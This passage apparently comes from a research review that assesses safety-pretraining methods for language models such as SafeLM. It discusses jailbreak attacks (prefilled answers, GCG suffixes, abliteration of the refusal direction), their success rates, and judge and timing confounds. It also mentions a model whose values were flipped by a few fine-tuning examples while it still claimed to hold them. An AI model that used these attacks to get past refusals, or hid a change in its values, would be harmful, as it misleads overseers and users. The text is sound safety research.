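A probe can show that information about harm is present in a model and easy to read, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses. In the fine-tuned models that Guo and colleagues studied, it did not. Similarly, in the timing experiment, the model with the cleanest separation was not the safest under ordinary sampling.

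The probe's labels also favour models trained on tags. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements SafeLM's team had also used to train a classifier for harmful pages, so the tags and the labels are based on similar judgements of what is harmful.

Sam and colleagues suggest that better separation could help monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harm. But at an AUC of 0.8, a monitor would still rank the harmless text as more harmful in one of every five pairs of harmful and harmless texts. The texts were also web pages rather than answers to users.

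Cleaner separation may even help an attacker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* removed the refusal direction from its models' activations, which made all of them easy to jailbreak. The models trained on moral reflections lost the most resistance. One explanation the paper offers is that a sharper internal representation of harm is easier to find and cancel out.

### Does a model need to learn language first?

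To explain why a short delay often helps, Sam and colleagues compare models to people, who usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. A model may similarly benefit from learning general knowledge before the safety measures begin.

The results give mixed support to the idea that early safety text gets in the way of learning language and facts. If it did, the model that started at 0% should have scored worse on general ability, but it had the highest average. It also did best with SafeBeam on the three standard tests, where the idea predicts that a later start would do better.

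Measures that start 20% of the way through pretraining, after 120 billion tokens, also start long after a 1.7-billion-parameter model has learned grammar and many common facts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* estimates that 100 billion tokens is already about three times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size.

Starting the measures at 1% and 5% of pretraining would test the explanation better. If a model only needs to learn the basics first, starting after 6 billion or 30 billion tokens should work about as well as starting after 120 billion.

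### Timing or amount

When the measures start later, the model also trains on less safety text. The model that started them at 60% of pretraining trained on 240 billion tokens of the mixture with the measures, compared with 600 billion for the one that started at 0%. Any difference between the two could come from the amount of safety text as well as the timing.

Sam and colleagues reply that the effects do not rise steadily with how much of the mixture a model sees. With ordinary sampling, models given the mixture from 20% of the way through pretraining were often safer than models given it from the start, even though they saw a fifth less of it.

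This rules out the idea that more safety text is always better, but there could still be a best amount, beyond which more text adds nothing or does harm. The reply also doesn't address the results that favour the earliest start. On the standard tests with SafeBeam and in the probe test, the model that had seen the most safety text did best, as we would expect if only the amount mattered. To separate the effect of timing from that of amount, researchers could spread a fixed quantity of safety text over the whole of pretraining for one model and pack it into the last 40% for another.

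The August 2026 version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares two times to start training on an assistant's moral reflections on web pages. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same reflections only in midtraining, the final stage. To keep the amounts of training equal, the researchers showed the second model the annotated pages again in midtraining but trained it only on the reflections.

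They ran the comparison at two model sizes and tested behaviour in several ways. One test uses moral dilemmas with two options. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. In another test, the model chooses which of four actions complies with the written principles behind the reflections. The table shows how many percentage points better the model with early reflections did.

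| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions about the principles | About 7 | 14 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No advantage | No advantage |

Starting early changed the models' stated values, and the effect grew with scale. It did not make them harder to jailbreak, and the model with late reflections resisted jailbreaks as well or slightly better. The researchers suspect that recently seen reflections strengthen the refusals that models then learn in post-training.

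The advantage on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the example answers came from the same assistant character as the reflections. In both tests of values, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to written options. Choosing well among written options is easier than acting well in a long task.

When further training on chemistry material weakened the models' refusals, those that had seen reflections from the start had no clear advantage either. This conflicts with the experiment by Sam and colleagues, where early starts did help after mathematics training.

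The difference in measures may explain the conflict, since moral reflections contain no dialogues in which someone refuses a request. Alternatively, the early-start models in the mathematics experiment may have lasted longer because they had seen more refusals, regardless of when they saw them.

### Evidence from music and chemistry

Research on ordinary topics gives more support to starting early. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of music text between pretraining and post-training. They then fine-tuned the 135-million-parameter models on chemistry and measured how well the models still predicted music text.

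Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. The researchers conclude that it is best to put some of the text in each stage, because post-training teaches the skill quickly and early exposure makes it last.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues continued post-training until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then looked almost identical, and the benefit of early exposure appeared only after the chemistry training. If refusals behave in the same way, testing a model straight after post-training will miss much of the benefit of starting early. But predicting music text is very different from refusing a harmful request, and the experiment compared pretraining with post-training, not early with late pretraining.

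The best time can also depend on how much text a developer has. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, mixed specialised text into the pretraining of models with 1 billion parameters. With 300 million tokens of music text, mixing it in from the start worked well. With only 30 million, adding it in the last 20 billion of 200 billion tokens worked better. The researchers blame overfitting, which happens when a model sees the same text too many times. The number of repeats is:

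repeats = pretraining tokens × share of specialised text ÷ size of the specialised set

At a 1% share of the training data, a set of 30 million tokens repeats about 67 times over 200 billion tokens, but only about 7 times if it is used just in the last 20 billion. The advantage of the late start can't come only from less repetition, because it also did better than a 0.1% share from the start, which gives about 7 repeats too. This is a reason for a developer with a small set of refusal dialogues to save them for late in pretraining.

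### How much a late start can do

Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI systems affected base models most when added late in pretraining. After post-training, the model that had seen these documents throughout pretraining did only slightly better than the one that had seen them only late, even though it had seen about ten times as many. This result is weak evidence for starting early.

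What a model learns late can be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping business. The documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when breaking it would be more profitable. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

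Changing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter lowered this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues did not train a model on the charter from the start of pretraining, so their experiment shows that training introduced late can be fragile, but not whether starting earlier would have made it more robust.

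## How far the combined measures reduce jailbreaks

Maini and colleagues report that SafeLM, which combines all the measures, complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text. Both attack success rates (ASRs) come from the same test, which differs from what most people would call a jailbreak.

### What the 8.4% measures

Before the test, the researchers fine-tune both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then send harmful requests in plain words, without adding an optimised suffix or writing the start of the answer. The 8.4% therefore measures how well SafeLM's refusals survive harmless further training, not how well the model resists deliberate attempts to trick it.

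The fine-tuning is easy to miss because Maini and colleagues do not mention it in the abstract of the conference version, where they give the reduction as a result "on standard LLM safety benchmarks."

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a testing standard from an industry consortium, distinguishes baseline safety, which is how a model responds to ordinary, sensitive or openly harmful requests, from jailbreak robustness, which is whether that behaviour holds under adversarial pressure. It tests both, because a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. SafeLM's original tests use only baseline requests, though the fine-tuning makes them harder to refuse.

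Maini and colleagues tested the models at three stages:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Pretraining with the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, continuing harmful text openings | 44% | 11% |
| After safety post-training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After fine-tuning on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The ordinary model's rate before fine-tuning may have been somewhat higher than "near zero". Maini and colleagues also write that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the rate to 38.8%, which implies that it started at about 10%.

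In both columns, the rate after fine-tuning is close to the base model's rate, which fits the idea that a fine-tuned model drifts back towards its pretraining behaviour. But the base models had to continue text while the finished models had to answer requests, so the similar numbers could be a coincidence.

An ASR of 8.4% would still be high for a model that could do serious damage. If each request had an independent 8.4% chance of success, someone who sent ten requests would get at least one harmful answer 58% of the time (1 − 0.916¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to refuse some kinds of request almost every time and answer others almost every time.

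### Whether the result depends on SafeBeam

The 8.4% attack success rate probably requires SafeBeam, the decoding method that avoids text likely to lead to the harmfulness tag. With rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral-education text but no tags, the rate was 20.0%. The further fall of 11.6 points must come from the tags, from SafeBeam or from both. Li and colleagues say the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. The base model's 11% may also depend on SafeBeam, since Maini and colleagues found an improvement both with and without it but do not say which setting gave the 11%.

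Someone who downloads the model and runs it in the usual way should therefore expect a jailbreak success rate closer to 20% than to 8.4%, which is still about half the ordinary model's rate. The developers most likely to weaken an open model through harmless fine-tuning are those who aren't thinking about safety, and they are unlikely to install a special decoding method.

The released base model may not support SafeBeam. The example code on locuslab's page for the model loads a file whose name lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not harmfulness tags. If the name lists every measure used, the model never learned to predict the tags, and SafeBeam would rank candidates by a meaningless number.

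### Adding the measures one at a time

Maini and colleagues pretrained models on five mixtures to see what each kind of text contributes. The second mixture leaves out every page that scored above 0, and each later mixture adds something to the one in the row above. All the rates were measured after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | ASR | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
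| Raw web text | 38.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Score-0 pages only | 43.8% | +5.0 | +13% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 | −23% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 | −25% |
| Plus moral-education text | 20.0% | −5.1 | −20% |

Moral education brought the smallest of the three reductions, both in points and in relative terms, although Maini and colleagues write that it "brings the largest gain". Rewriting brought the largest fall in points, and refusal dialogues brought the largest relative fall. About half of the fall from rewriting only made up for the harm done by keeping only score-0 pages. The model with rewritten pages was 5.2 points better than the one trained on raw web text.

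We can't tell from the table which measure works best, because the researchers added them in a single order. Refusal dialogues and moral-education articles come from the same harmful pages and teach overlapping lessons, so the drop measured for whichever is added first may include the effect they share. Suppose that adding only the articles to the mixture with rewritten pages would have lowered the ASR from 33.6% to 24%. If the articles had been added first, they would have accounted for a drop of 9.6 points and the refusal dialogues for only 4.0, whereas in the table the refusal dialogues account for the larger drop.

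Testing every combination of the three measures on top of the score-0 pages would take eight models. Sam and colleagues needed six or seven days per run on 32 chips, so eight runs would take about seven or eight weeks on the same hardware. Even one extra model, trained with articles but no refusal dialogues, would help.

Each of the three additions also increases the amount of synthetic text about harm, so the model in the last row was trained on more discussion of crime, hatred and abuse than the model in the second row, and in more formats. Some of the benefit attributed to refusals or moral reasoning could come from the larger amount of this text. Training a model on extra rewritten pages in place of the dialogues and articles would help separate the two explanations.

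### How much could be chance

Maini and colleagues appear to have trained each model once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety scores after fine-tuning can vary a great deal. They fine-tuned two open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each of two sets of harmless instructions. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, and then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

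In the most extreme case, the smaller model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests across five runs. If the results are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, and two runs of the same experiment would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time.

Two of the four steps in SafeLM's table, the rise with score-0 pages and the fall with moral-education text, are about 5 points each, and either could be partly or wholly chance. The comparison with Fraser and colleagues' result is rough, because that result was the worst case they found and their test used different requests and training methods. The full fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much too large to explain by chance, and all three additions lowered the rate.

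Based on outside evidence from O'Brien and colleagues and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, filtering out harmful pages is unlikely to help much against jailbreaks. That evidence does not confirm that filtering makes a model worse after mathematics training.

Even a single model can give inconsistent answers. One of the models that Fraser and colleagues tested scolded a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse when the user repeated the request. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the training and the test, despite the extra resources this takes. The easiest improvement for SafeLM would be to repeat only the last stage, fine-tuning the finished model on school mathematics, with several random seeds for every row of the table. This stage takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining does, but repeating it would not capture variation between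 pretraining runs.

The content of the fine-tuning data also affects how much safety a model loses. Fraser and colleagues had a model write its own answers to the harmless instructions and then trained it on them. Its safety fell much less than when it was trained on answers written by people. SafeLM's advantage could likewise be larger or smaller after training on other harmless data, such as legal documents or customer emails, than after training on school mathematics.

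In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) edited the internal workings of the models that the SafeLM team released for each stage and found that the model trained with all the measures kept refusing best. They tested each model on only 50 harmful prompts.

### Attacks designed to get past refusals

Li and colleagues tested SafeLM against a kind of attack that the original evaluation did not include. They compared it with their own model, which had safety post-training but no added safety measures in pretraining. Both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

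For each attack, the table shows the share of answers that a judge counted as complying with the harmful request (first two columns) and the share that contained no common refusal phrase (last two columns). The attacks are the same ones used on the safety-verdict models, either 20 prefilled characters or a suffix found by GCG.

| Attack | Harmful, ordinary model | Harmful, SafeLM | Not refused, ordinary model | Not refused, SafeLM |
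|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 64.24% | 60.91% | 91.92% | 95.76% |
| GCG on DirectHarm4 | 21.19% | 24.89% | 89.93% | 79.45% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 35.70% | 23.55% | 33.93% | 55.56% |

Prefilling worked about equally well on both models. The 3.3-point difference is 11 of the 330 requests and could easily be due to chance. This is to be expected, because SafeLM's refusal dialogues never show a speaker stopping halfway through a harmful answer.

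Against GCG, SafeLM did slightly worse than the ordinary model on DirectHarm4 but clearly better on AdvBench. The AdvBench result is hard to attribute to stronger refusals, because SafeLM gave fewer recognisable refusals there than the ordinary model. At least 32% of its AdvBench answers were neither recognisable refusals nor harmful. Some may have been incoherent, as small models' answers under attack often are. Others may have been polite refusals in unusual wording, which a search for stock phrases would miss.

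The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With ordinary decoding, GCG worked about as well on the model that never received the safety measures as on the others. Li and colleagues probably used ordinary decoding for their GCG results, since they mention SafeBeam only in their fine-tuning tests.

In one of those tests, both models complied more than 75% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still complied more than 60% of the time, perhaps because a model trained to give harmful answers generates few safe continuations to choose from. If Li and colleagues used a version of SafeLM without tags, the result is weak evidence about SafeBeam itself.

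They see SafeLM's failures as a sign that a model can learn harmful behaviour from safe text. The tests don't establish this, because prefilling also works on models trained on plenty of harmful text, and SafeLM's post-training included harmful requests. Their experiment with invented compounds is better evidence, because they knew exactly what the models had been trained on.

### A comparison with several differences

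Besides having the safety measures, SafeLM was trained on six times as much pretraining text as the ordinary model in these tests, and it scored higher on general knowledge and common sense (51.73% compared with 47.56%). A more capable model is more likely to turn a prefilled opening into a coherent harmful answer, so the extra training may have raised SafeLM's ASR and hidden some of the measures' benefit.

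The post-training may also have favoured the ordinary model. The post-training data that Li and colleagues used includes answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, while SafeLM's has none. If the ordinary model was trained on these answers, as it seems to have been, SafeLM matched it on prefilling attacks without that training.

A fairer test would run the same attacks on SafeLM and on the version of the model trained on raw web text. The SafeLM team has released that version, which shares SafeLM's architecture and most of its training. Until someone runs this test, the outside tests show that SafeLM is easy to jailbreak with a prefilled answer, but they don't show how much easier it would be without its safety measures.

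### Why the rates differ between studies

Li and colleagues and the SafeLM team also disagree about what counts as harmful. Both judges are language models that answer yes or no, and their instructions are almost opposites:

| Kind of answer | Judge used for SafeLM | Judge used by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or very short help | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Discussing the harmful act without a firm refusal | Doesn't count | Counts |
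| A programming request answered with an outline but no code | Doesn't count | Counts |

One of SafeLM's failures shows how much the choice of judge can matter. When asked how to break into a government database, with a GCG suffix added to the request, SafeLM first replied that it had no personal experience. It then offered a "hypothetical scenario" in which the intruder would need the proper credentials and use them to get in. The judge used by Li and colleagues is meant to count this answer as a jailbreak because it complies with the request. The SafeLM team's judge would probably not, because the answer gives no usable help.

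The broad standard measures whether a model is willing to help, which is useful for models too weak to help with much. The narrow standard is closer to measuring actual harm, but a model can look safe under it just because it is incompetent.

The largest mismatch between the studies is between their ordinary base models. Given the same harmful openings to continue, the SafeLM team's model had a rate of 44% and Li and colleagues' model had a rate of 9.89%. The difference in judges can't explain this gap. If Li and colleagues used their usual judge, its broader definition should have produced the higher rate.

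Differences in training may account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues trained their ordinary model on only 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, while the SafeLM team's mixture also included programming discussions and synthetic textbooks. A model with less training may become incoherent before it writes anything the judge would count as harmful. Scoring the same set of answers with both judges would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

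The comparison within the original study shows a fall of three-quarters with SafeLM's measures, even though the 11% that Maini and colleagues report for SafeLM is slightly above the ordinary base model's 9.89%. Comparing only those two numbers would wrongly suggest that the measures do nothing. The 8.4% likewise can't be compared with the 60.91% for prefilling to work out how much harder one attack is than another. The requests, the judge, the fine-tuning and probably the decoding all changed.

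### Larger models

None of these studies tests the full SafeLM recipe on a model with more than 1.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues built their own safety-verdict models with up to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Guo and colleagues showed with an 8-billion-parameter model that the problem SafeLM addresses also exists in larger models. It is less certain that SafeLM's solution would work as well in them.

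A company that already uses preference optimisation may gain less from changing the pretraining text. Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM's comparison model to refuse using only supervised fine-tuning, and in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, far fewer attacks succeeded after preference optimisation. However, Maini and colleagues would expect refusals learned through preference optimisation to be fragile too.

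The verdict experiments suggested that larger models also learn more from each safety example. If refusals follow the same pattern, SafeLM's advantage would shrink as models get larger.

On the other hand, a larger model can combine more of the facts in its training data, so it may find more harmful uses for harmless ones, and its harmful answers are more likely to work. An attack success rate of 8.4% matters little in a model that can barely solve school mathematics problems, but would be a serious failure in one that can plan a cyberattack. The small-model results are therefore not a basis for setting an acceptable rate for a large model, even if the percentage reduction carries over.

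A developer could begin to answer the question without pretraining a large model from scratch. Sam and colleagues found that measures introduced 60% of the way through pretraining still made a base model safer. The developer could therefore take a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and finish its pretraining twice, once with SafeLM's text and once with ordinary text, then give both versions the same modern post-training. Testing both with direct requests, prefilling and GCG, before and after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning, would cover most of the gaps in the current evidence.
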